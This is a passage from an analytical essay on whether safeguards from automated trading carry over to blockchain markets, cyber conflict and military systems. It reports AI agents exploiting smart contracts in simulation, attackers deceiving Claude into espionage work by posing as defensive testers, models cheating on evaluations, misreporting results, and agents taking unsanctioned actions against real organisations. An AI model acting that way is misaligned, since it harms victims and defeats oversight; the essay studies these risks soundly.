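Automated trading has caused bounded damage partly because these safeguards surround it. The safeguards in turn depend on five transfer conditions.

| Condition | Safeguards that need it |
|---|---|
| One operator controls access | Pre-trade checks, price bands, halts |
| The operator can identify participants | Kill switches, audit trails, prosecution, margin |
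| Stopping is safe | Kill switches, halts |
| Someone can reverse results | Cancelled trades |
| A loser can leave | Margin, clearing |

**One operator controls access.** The CME could stop the E-mini because nobody could trade it anywhere else. American shares trade on many exchanges, so when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many of them on 6 May under its own rules, orders could go elsewhere. A halt in American shares now works only because every exchange must follow the same rules. Some blockchain markets have no operator who could call a halt. Where nobody controls access, a competitor that restrains its own systems may fall behind rivals that don't. This favours autonomous agents with few limits, though people would still have to negotiate any common limit.

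**The operator can identify participants.** Kirilenko and colleagues could sort more than 15,000 accounts because each trade carried an account number. If nobody can tell who did what, threats of punishment do little to deter, and a competitor can release an aggressive agent without being held responsible for the damage. The victim also has reason to have people check the evidence before retaliating, because an automatic response may hit the wrong party.

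When a market halts, traders keep their shares and money, and no rival can take them during the halt. The delay still hurts some traders, such as a fund that needs cash that day. In a contest where opponents can keep moving, a competitor that pauses alone loses ground. This disadvantage favours systems that continue without waiting for a person, which is why some writers on military AI fear a "flash war" that nobody can halt.

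An exchange can undo a sale because a share is an entry in a record. If an action can't be undone, a mistake does much more harm, so there is more reason to have a person decide beforehand. The exception is a contest in which the first irreversible move wins, because pausing for human approval may then be the worst mistake.

**A losing firm can leave the market.** A trading firm that has lost its capital closes, and its owners usually lose only what they invested, so they have little reason to break every rule to avoid defeat. A competitor that faces destruction or permanent loss of power may take great risks to survive, including relying on an agent it would not otherwise trust. The same stakes also make it dangerous to hand control to an agent, because a mistake by the agent could cause the defeat its owner fears.

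Even in finance these conditions don't always hold. In January 2015 the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the franc, which jumped so quickly that brokers could not close their clients' positions in time. Clients of one broker, FXCM, ended up owing it about $225 million more than they had deposited, and FXCM needed an emergency loan of $300 million. Someone who sells borrowed shares has no maximum loss, because the price of buying them back can rise without limit.

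Cancelling trades can also decide who wins. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. Traders who had sold nickel they didn't yet own, including a large Chinese producer, faced enormous losses. The exchange stopped trading and cancelled that day's trades, worth about $12 billion, because it feared that margin payments would bankrupt several of its members. The cancellation probably prevented a chain of defaults, but it did so by taking gains from people who had broken no rule. Two investment firms sued over their lost profits and failed.

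Governments sometimes rescue a failing firm because its collapse would harm many others. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and credit became hard to get around the world. The next day the government lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, because AIG had guaranteed so many other firms' investments that its failure would have spread the losses further. An institution that expects such a rescue can take larger risks than its own capital would justify, whether people or programs do its trading. Officials settled both cases within a few days, with incomplete information and no rule for deciding which firm to save.

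## Blockchain markets without most of the safeguards

A blockchain is a record of balances and payments that many computers keep in identical copies, with no company in charge. Markets on public blockchains such as Ethereum have some features of an ordinary exchange but lack others, so comparing the two gives some idea of which features keep trading programs narrow.

| Feature | Stock exchange | Ethereum |
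|---|---|---|
| Score | Money | Money |
| Rules of a trade | Published, run by the exchange | Public code, run by the network |
| Available moves | A short list of orders | Anything a user can program |
| Who decides which trade goes first | The exchange, by price and time | Whoever assembles the next batch |
| Identity of traders | Known to brokers | An address that need not lead to a name |
| Halts | Automatic and market-wide | None for the whole network, though some platforms can pause |
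| Reversing a trade | The exchange can cancel it | Very rare |

Ethereum accepts fewer types of message than Nasdaq but hardly limits what users can do with them. A user can send money, send data to a program stored on the blockchain (a *smart contract*), or add a new program, which can contain almost any instructions. Smart contracts also hold their users' money, and a message to a badly written one can sometimes take money that belongs to a stranger, whereas an order sent to Nasdaq can't take shares out of someone else's account.

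### How transactions wait, and who puts them in order

A new transaction spreads across the network and waits, usually visible to anyone, until someone includes it in a *block*, the next batch of entries in the record. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied this waiting period in *Flash Boys 2.0*. At that time, *miners* competed to add blocks by spending computing power, and the winner chose the order of the transactions. Each sender offered a fee, and miners generally put the transactions with the highest fees first. A sender could resend a transaction with a higher fee.

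On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently by mistake. A program could buy the token cheaply and sell it to this person in a single transaction, and Ethereum would cancel the whole transaction if either half failed. The trade was worth about $267 and carried almost no risk. Two bots sent 85 bids in less than 14 seconds to have their transactions processed first. The winning bid came after about five seconds, at more than five times the opening price, and cost only about $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for a transaction that failed.

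A miner could also have ignored both bids and made the trade himself. Daian and colleagues called everything a miner could gain by choosing, reordering or inserting transactions *miner-extractable value*. In one block, a single trade made 101.6 ether (Ethereum's currency), while the official reward for adding the block was 3 ether. When the gain is that large, a miner may try to replace blocks that others have already added. In one of Daian and colleagues' examples, renting enough computing power to rewrite a day of the blockchain's history would cost $1.78 million and bring in $2 million.

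Ethereum replaced miners in 2022 with *validators*, who put up a deposit they can lose for breaking the rules. As Aldridge describes, a specialised *block builder* now chooses and orders a batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a validator proposes it to the network. The frequent batch auction that Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted for stock markets also processes orders in batches, but the trades in an Ethereum block execute one after another at different prices. The builder sees the orders first and may add its own.

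### A sandwich trade in numbers

Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Users trade with a pool that holds two assets, and a formula sets the price. In a *constant-product pool*, the two quantities multiplied together must stay the same:

*x* × *y* = *k*.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,176,000 in a digital coin that tracks the dollar, so that a very small purchase costs $1,176 per token. A user offers $25,000 and will accept no fewer than 20 tokens. If nobody interfered, the pool would end up with 979.18 tokens and $1,201,000, and the user would receive 20.82 tokens.

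A bot sees the order waiting and gets one transaction placed just before it and another just after it. Traders call this a *sandwich*.

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Who pays what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,176,000 | 1,000 | |
| Bot buys | 1,200,000 | 980 | Bot pays $24,000 for 20 tokens |
| User buys | 1,225,000 | 960 | User pays $25,000 for 20 tokens |
| Bot sells | 1,200,000 | 980 | Bot receives $25,000 for 20 tokens |

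The bot makes $1,000, less fees, without knowing anything about the token's value. The user gets the 20 tokens he said he would accept, but misses out on tokens worth about $960. If the user's trade had gone first, the bot would have bought and sold at the same price and lost its fees. The whole profit comes from the order of the transactions, so the bot will pay almost $1,000 to whoever controls that order.

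Daian and colleagues counted only trades that guaranteed a gain in every asset involved, and found at least $6 million in such gains up to March 2019. Kaihua Qin and colleagues later counted sandwiches, arbitrage and forced sales of borrowers' collateral, and estimated profits of about $540 million over the 32 months to August 2021, including about $174 million from sandwiches.

A different trading rule would remove these profits. Aldridge, who works for a company developing a rival design, cites a proposal by Canidio and Fritsch to execute every trade in a block at one price. The bot would then buy and sell at the same price, however it arranged the transactions.

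### How the contest spread beyond trading

Sandwich traders profit by trading, but the largest gains on blockchains have often come from other methods, beginning with Ethereum's first crisis. In 2016, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. That June, an attacker found that the contract paid out withdrawals before recording them. The attacker repeated a withdrawal request before the contract updated its records, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

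The contract's rules prevented the attacker from moving the money for about a month, while people argued about what to do. Some wanted to change the ledger and return the money, while others held that the code was the agreement and the attacker had kept to it. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The people running the network had changed the result after the contest was over, and no trading program could have planned for that by studying prices.

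Such rewrites are rare but still happen. Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, changed its ledger to recover $9 million lost in the hack of the exchange Balancer, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a platform that lent money against its users' trading positions, without rewriting anything or breaking any code. The law firm WilmerHale explains the scheme in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). Eisenberg opened two accounts with opposite bets on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then pushed the price up by buying large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, and borrowed against the bet that had gained. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, so he borrowed against the other bet too. By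 the end he had borrowed nearly everything on the platform.

Holders of MNGO voted on how to run the platform, and the account behind the trades then used tokens it had taken to vote for a settlement on its own terms. That proposal failed, but the holders later approved a deal under which about $67 million was returned and Eisenberg kept about $47 million.

In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that the offences took place in New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing in evidence showed that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay.

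The ruling therefore doesn't establish that whatever the code allows is legal. As WilmerHale points out, the judge assessed the purchases on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software permitted. Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They added that people controlled the platform and could pause it, as those people did in response to Eisenberg's scheme, although he already had the money by then.

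In the third case, the targets were sandwich bots. A bot's purchase loses money without its later sale, so the bot sends both privately as a bundle. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran validators, sent transactions designed to attract these bots. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts 'Code Is Law' on trial*, their validator then sent a false signature that let them see the block's contents early. They replaced the rest of the bots' bundles with their own transactions and made about $25 million. The network penalized them 1 ether, or about $1,800, for the false signature.

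The brothers' trial for wire fraud and money laundering ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, relying partly on the Eisenberg ruling. She found no false statement, because the bait transactions contained no promise to the bots and prosecutors hadn't shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. A validator who signs could also be accepting the penalty for not publishing one.

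Judge Clarke contrasted this with spoofing, where the orders themselves can mislead because the rules of regulated markets forbid spoofing. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She gave no opinion on whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime.

The brothers' acquittal is also more secure than Eisenberg's. Under a 1977 US Supreme Court decision, prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury. They can appeal one that sets aside a guilty verdict, as Eisenberg's did, because a successful appeal would only restore the jury's verdict.

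### AI agents and faulty contracts

People planned all three of these schemes. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of whether AI agents could find and exploit such flaws on their own. The researchers collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and gave agents an hour to attack each one on a simulated copy of the blockchain, with no real money at risk. An agent succeeded if its profit exceeded a small threshold.

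Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, taking a simulated $550 million. Some of these attacks may have appeared in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined the contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. The three best models together succeeded on 19 of these, or 56 per cent, worth up to $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of that value, so the reported doubling of takings every 1.3 months depends heavily on a few large cases.

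All of those contracts were known to be faulty. In a more realistic test, two models searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Xiao and colleagues reported the search cost for one of the models, $3,476, so its search only just paid for itself.

Later models did better when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the simulation with 12 newer cases in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent Anthropic model, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, while the next best model took about $20 million.

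The agents in these experiments were mostly bounded systems under the definition used here, because people gave them a target, a time limit and an isolated computer. Within those limits, they could write programs, test them and choose their own steps, which is far more freedom than an order-entry program has. Their score was as clear as a trading firm's daily profit, but it rewarded theft, and the simulated blockchain let them carry it out. Developers can use the same agents to find flaws before a contract goes live, but if nobody can change the contract afterwards, any flaw they miss can't be fixed.

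### Why narrow bots still win

Blockchain traders could measure their gains as exactly as any trading firm, yet they also competed by exploiting software flaws, votes and the ledger itself. A clear score is therefore not enough to keep competition narrow. The obvious explanation for why competition stays narrower in ordinary markets is that they have gatekeepers who reject message types that aren't on a permitted list, know who the traders are and can undo trades.

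The comparison is imperfect because blockchains differ from conventional markets in other ways too. They keep large sums inside new software that anyone can read, and the law there is less settled. Gatekeepers also don't stop everything, since people traded on stolen press releases despite them. Gatekeepers make moves outside the order book harder and riskier, but we can't tell from these cases how much any one safeguard contributes.

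Even without most of the safeguards, narrow programs did well at recurring tasks. Daian and colleagues found that a few addresses took most of the profits they measured, and some stayed in the lead for months. The winning bot typically kept 65 per cent of the revenue. Bots bidding against each other mostly settled on raising their offers by 12.5 per cent, the smallest increase that one common program allowed, which left more of the profit for the winner and less for the miners. The bots didn't need broad knowledge of the world, because each pool's formula is fixed and the same kinds of opportunity recur.

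This supports the case for bounded systems, but only to a limited extent. Daian and colleagues looked for one kind of trade, so they were bound to find programs that specialise in it. Their data also end in March 2019, before any capable general agent existed to compete with those programs.

The Peraire-Bueno case shows how such a specialist can lose. The bots were good at sandwich trades, but the brothers beat them by manipulating the software that delivers blocks, which the bots' design assumed would work normally. More recently, Protos reported that a well-known bot, JaredFromSubway.eth, had lost $7.5 million to a trap. A wider range of moves clearly helped the brothers, but they created it themselves by setting up companies and validators in advance, and nothing in the case required an autonomous agent. The smart-contract studies suggest that software can now do part of such work, but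 they don't test whether an agent could choose the target, prepare for months and keep the money afterwards.

The missing safeguards affect human control in different ways. Pseudonymity favours aggressive agents, but it gives their owners less protection when the owners want to spend the money. Foreign authorities froze $3 million of the brothers' gains. Irreversible transactions are a reason to have humans approve trades, but a sandwich bot can't wait for approval because the next block is at most 12 seconds away. A fund doesn't need to let anyone withdraw a third of its money in an afternoon, and its contract can include a delay to give people time to object.

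## Which trading lessons hold in cyber conflict

Cyber conflict is the struggle between people who break into computers and people who try to keep them out. Criminals break in for money, and governments do it to spy on or sabotage one another. Like trading, cyber conflict is fast, technical and partly automatic, but it lacks most of what an exchange provides.

### How a network differs from an exchange

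A matching engine handles every order by the same rules, whatever the traders have done before. In cyber conflict, the competitors build and alter the systems they are fighting over. A company picks its own computers and decides who may log in. An intruder who obtains an administrator's account can create more accounts or stop the computers from recording what he does. The company can respond by repairing the flaw he used or disconnecting a whole department. Each move changes what both sides can do next, so nobody can list all the possible actions in advance.

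Some security planning does start from a list of places to guard. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) describes a system at Los Angeles airport based on a game in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker picks the best response. That works when the defender knows which places need guarding, but a network intruder may come in through a supplier's software that nobody had thought to guard. The possibility of unforeseen attacks favours agents that can devise new moves, in defence as well as attack. But a network's owner can also remove some of the attacker's options by taking systems offline, and people who know the business should choose which systems it can do without.

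An exchange knows which account sent each order, but a company under attack often sees only the last computer the attack passed through, which may belong to another victim. Attackers therefore have more reason to use aggressive agents, since they are less likely to be identified and punished. Defenders have more reason to let a person decide whether to retaliate, because an automated response could hit the wrong target. The same is true in any contest whose participants are hard to identify.

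Defenders also have trouble measuring success, because success is an attack that did not happen. Suppose each of many similar companies has a 10 per cent chance of a serious break-in every year, and a new defence halves it. The chance of avoiding a break-in for five years is 77 per cent with the defence and 59 per cent without it, so five years without a break-in is weak evidence that the defence works. The expected reduction in break-ins reaches two standard deviations, the threshold used earlier for trading programs, after about 144 company-years. An insurer with 144 clients using the defence could collect that much evidence in a year, if attackers kept to their old methods. An attacker can measure success much more easily, because he can see at once whether he has the files.

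### Hacking contests with published rules

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has twice turned part of this struggle into a game with fixed rules. DARPA (2016) described its Cyber Grand Challenge as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven systems defended their own copies of a set of programs and attacked their rivals' copies. In each round, a system's score for each program was

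availability × security × evaluation.

Availability measured, from 0 to 1, how well the program still worked. Security was 1 if any rival had proved a flaw in the system's copy and 2 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals whose copies the system had broken.

Installing a repair took a program out of service for a round, so it scored 0 for that round. If nobody was attacking the program and the system was not exploiting rivals' copies, leaving it alone scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, so an unnecessary repair lost 2 points. If a rival was already exploiting the flaw, the program scored only 1 per round, and a repair broke even after two rounds. A bounded system could calculate whether a repair was worthwhile because DARPA had supplied the scoring formula. The manager of a real network has to guess how much harm the interruption will do and how likely an attack is.

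Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the contest. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on a later winning system, the contest used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, and the systems relied on techniques such as *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones crash it. Mayhem then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

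For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and repair them without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Under the scoring rules described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed and up to 6 for repairing it. It could also gain up to 7 points by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. Late proofs and repairs earned as little as half the points, and systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their total.

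Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

The three prize-winners combined language models with older tools in different proportions.

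| Team | Score | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Many independent methods at once, including several kinds of fuzzing and eight repair agents |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Fixed workflows, with language models only where conventional tools fell short |
| Theori | 210.7 | Language-model agents at the centre, with basic fuzzing alongside |

Even the restrained design used language models heavily, making more than 100,000 requests to them (Trail of Bits, 2025). At the other end of the range, Theori's leader said its system would still work without the conventional parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 spent by all the teams, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

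The scores don't show which design was best, because much of Team Atlanta's lead came from staying online. The next two teams' systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one challenge filled their disks. Theori would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty for wrong submissions.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, therefore tested some of the methods separately. Ordinary fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often accept only inputs in a complicated format. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models. A model can read the code, work out what format an input needs and write one that reaches the flaw.

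Fuzzing tests software by feeding it millions of inputs to make it crash. A program that needs little computing power can do this well, and a crash is an unmistakable signal. Fuzzing resembles high-frequency trading in that the same kind of problem recurs and a computer can check the result automatically. Specialised tools keep their value in such tasks.

### Longer attacks

After finding a flaw in a company's network, an intruder still has to explore the network, obtain passwords, move between computers and recognise what is worth taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation called The Last Ones to find out whether a model can do all this. It has about 20 computers and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

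The test uses a general-purpose model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, using ordinary security-testing software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results in May for a newer version of the same Anthropic model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

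| Model | Simulation | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None, with an average of 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

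Long chains of steps demand high reliability at each step. If a system succeeds at each step with probability *p* and can't recover from a failure, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². At 90 per cent per step, that is only about 3 per cent. Completing three runs in ten requires a *p* of about 96 per cent, and six in ten requires about 98 per cent, so small gains in general reliability can double the number of successful attacks. A tool that is excellent at two kinds of step but useless at a third can't complete the chain alone. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again.

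The Last Ones had a weakly defended network and a route that AISI had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, the simulation in the last three rows of the table, had stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months on it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only their objective, which was to gain control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

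These results come with large qualifications. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on security, said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

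Narrow programs are enough to win in trading, but not in attacks of this kind. In Zero Energy, the models succeeded by finding routes that the network's builders had not planned, and a tool limited to a list of known methods would have needed luck to find them. AISI did not run such a tool for comparison, though, so the tests show what general models can do but not how much better they are than specialised software. The models also relied on specialised software throughout, and part of their general skill was knowing which narrow tool to use next and what to do when it failed.

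Two earlier hacking contests hint at how a system performs in an environment it wasn't designed for. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that four AI teams solved 19 of 20 puzzles in a contest where everything could run on the competitor's own computer. In a second contest, many of the 62 tasks required interacting with other machines, and the best AI team solved 20. The tasks were also harder, so the change of environment explains only part of the drop.

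### What people still did in a real campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign it had discovered that September. The company concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

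People chose the targets and built the framework that divided the work into tasks. They also falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then scouted the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, such as to approve the move from scouting to breaking in or to decide which data to take.

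Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence to verify it.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures Claude's share of the work, not its authority. Claude did most of the tactical work while people made the strategic decisions, as in a trading firm, but it had far more freedom to choose its methods than any trading program has.

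Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems with people in the loop. The size of that advantage depends on how often the agent would otherwise have to wait for a person. Suppose an attack needs six human decisions, each delaying it by ten minutes. These would add an hour to the median Zero Energy run of 15.4 hours, so removing the people would make the attack only about 6 per cent faster. The gain would be about 19 per cent for the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

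The number of targets creates more pressure to drop human supervision than the speed of any single attack does. If each target requires an hour of decisions, one person can supervise attacks on 30 organisations in less than a week, but 3,000 organisations would take 3,000 hours. A criminal group that will rob anyone has good reason to drop supervision and accept some mistakes. A spy service has more to lose, because an AI agent that breaks into the wrong ministry may expose the whole operation or start a diplomatic crisis.

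Attackers have continued to use AI since then. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The article doesn't report how those attackers divided the work, so the 2025 campaign remains the most useful case here.

### Fast defence under human direction

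Defenders need speed more than attackers do, because an attacker can choose when to begin. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. The AI Cyber Challenge suggests that bounded software systems can repair some flaws that quickly. Its systems had a specified task, a budget and a deadline, and could submit only a few kinds of answer.

A defence program can also isolate a computer that seems to be under an intruder's control. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and its program wrongly isolates one in 5,000 of them each day. Two employees a day lose their connection for an hour, which is worth accepting to stop real intruders quickly. But if one of the machines runs a hospital's ventilators, the same rule could kill someone. People can decide in advance which machines to exempt, and the program can then act in seconds.

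The lesson about using fast tactical systems within plans that people have chosen carries over quite well to cyber defence. It depends on speed and on separating urgent decisions from those that can wait, and both conditions exist in cyber defence. Defenders don't need a complete list of the attacker's moves, because isolating a computer can work even when nobody knows how the intruder got in. Similarly, the 2010 pause in E-mini trading worked before anyone had explained the crash.

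We lack a test of such a defence against the newest attackers. Neither of AISI's simulations had anyone responding to the attack, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. They also don't show that it couldn't. If attackers can change their methods faster than people can revise the plan, a bounded defence will keep following outdated instructions. Defenders would then need systems with more freedom to investigate and improvise, but only inside the defenders' own networks.

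### Who gets a useful score

Some parts of hacking provide as much feedback as a trading firm gets. Developers can test thousands of attempts automatically because the results are easy to check, such as whether a password works or a program crashes. Models have improved rapidly at tasks of this kind. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two models it tested were well ahead of that trend.

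Defenders can measure their success as attackers do by attacking their own systems. The AI Cyber Challenge did this on a large scale, using planted flaws to make software safety something that could be scored by counting. But finding a flaw is easier to score than repairing it. Zhang and colleagues gave a 2025 version of Claude Code a working proof of each flaw and asked for repairs. Experts read the 53 repairs that passed every automatic test and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place, and others broke something that the tests didn't cover. The two highest-scoring teams' systems did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their repairs were still wrong.

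A passed test is therefore a proxy, and a system trained on it would learn to pass tests. Attack scores have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI checked for cheating took forbidden or unintended shortcuts, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs.

Feedback on a whole organisation's security is much worse, judging by the 144 company-years. A manager who rewards a defence system for the number of attacks it blocks may get one that counts every harmless probe as an attack. The lesson about learning from a score therefore holds for the separate skills of attack, and for defence wherever someone can stage a realistic attack. It fails for what the company's directors care about, which is how much security to buy and what to protect first. For now, this keeps people in charge of those choices, though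 they may not make them well.

### Shutting things down

Market halts depend on five conditions, and cyber conflict only half meets the first. A company can cut off access to its own network, but nobody can stop all the attackers at once.

The developers of AI models come closest to having such a switch. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts as it identified them, much as a broker can block a client. This works only while attackers depend on a model that someone else runs. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy that nobody else can turn off. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Blocking attackers' access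 is therefore still useful, but it may keep any given level of cyber ability from them for less than a year.

Halting a network also does more harm than halting a market usually does, because users lose the online services that depend on it. Engadget reports that some of the British Department for Work and Pensions' online services had been down for days after an AI-powered attack. An attacker who knows that a company will disconnect its network at the first alarm can do damage just by setting off alarms.

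Reversal works for only some kinds of harm. A company with good backups can restore files that an intruder has destroyed or locked, but it can't recall files that the intruder has copied. This fits fairly well with the NCSC's advice that organisations prepare to isolate and restore damaged systems while keeping their most important services running. Emergency shutdown therefore carries over from trading as a local measure, which each organisation has to build and rehearse for itself. A program with a limited scope can carry out the shutdown, but people should decide beforehand what it may switch off.

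### Broad skill without broad goals

All the successful systems described here had narrow goals set by people, and none gained anything by choosing its own goals. The machines in DARPA's contests earned points under a published formula. The models in Zero Energy had to take control of one part of one network. In the espionage campaign, people chose the victims and the data.

Attackers benefited from freedom to choose their methods. The strongest ones chose their own intermediate steps, moved between very different kinds of task and made tools they needed. Their goals were as specific as a trading program's, but their methods were nearly as varied as an autonomous agent's, so they fall between the two types of system that the argument from trading contrasts. The evidence from cyber conflict therefore supports a need for broad skill and considerable freedom of action, but not for autonomous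 goals.

These tests don't rule out a need for agents with broad objectives, because none of them compared an agent that had a narrow objective with an equally capable one given a broad objective, such as weakening a rival country over several years. In a long campaign, an agent might do better if it could drop a target that has become useless and choose a better one. But people can also make that decision, and it can usually wait until morning.

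Narrow goals are a weaker safeguard in cyber conflict than in trading, because the environment doesn't also limit what agents can do. A trading agent can act on an exchange only through the messages the exchange accepts, but a hacking agent has to be able to do unexpected things to other people's computers to be useful. Even a narrow task doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its assigned boundary. In July 2026, agents under evaluation broke into a real company's systems. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

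The owner of such an agent therefore has a reason to limit what it can reach as well as what it is told to do. An attacker may not bother, because most of the damage falls on strangers. The reason is stronger for a government that may have to explain the damage to another government, and for a company that tests its own defences on systems connected to other people's.

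## Which trading lessons hold in military conflict

Armed forces let computers decide when to fire decades before AI agents could break into a network. They started with situations where, as on an exchange, the side that reacts first usually wins and people react too slowly.

### Fast tasks under human orders

A missile travelling at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about half a minute. In that time a ship's crew would have to notice it, decide that it is hostile and launch something to stop it, perhaps while other missiles arrive from other directions. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that the usual solution is an air defence system with an automatic mode, which countries have had since at least the 1980s. Once people switch it on, the machine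 finds incoming threats and shoots them down.

Such a defence is a bounded system, like a high-frequency trading program, and the lesson that competition removes people from split-second decisions applies to it almost unchanged.

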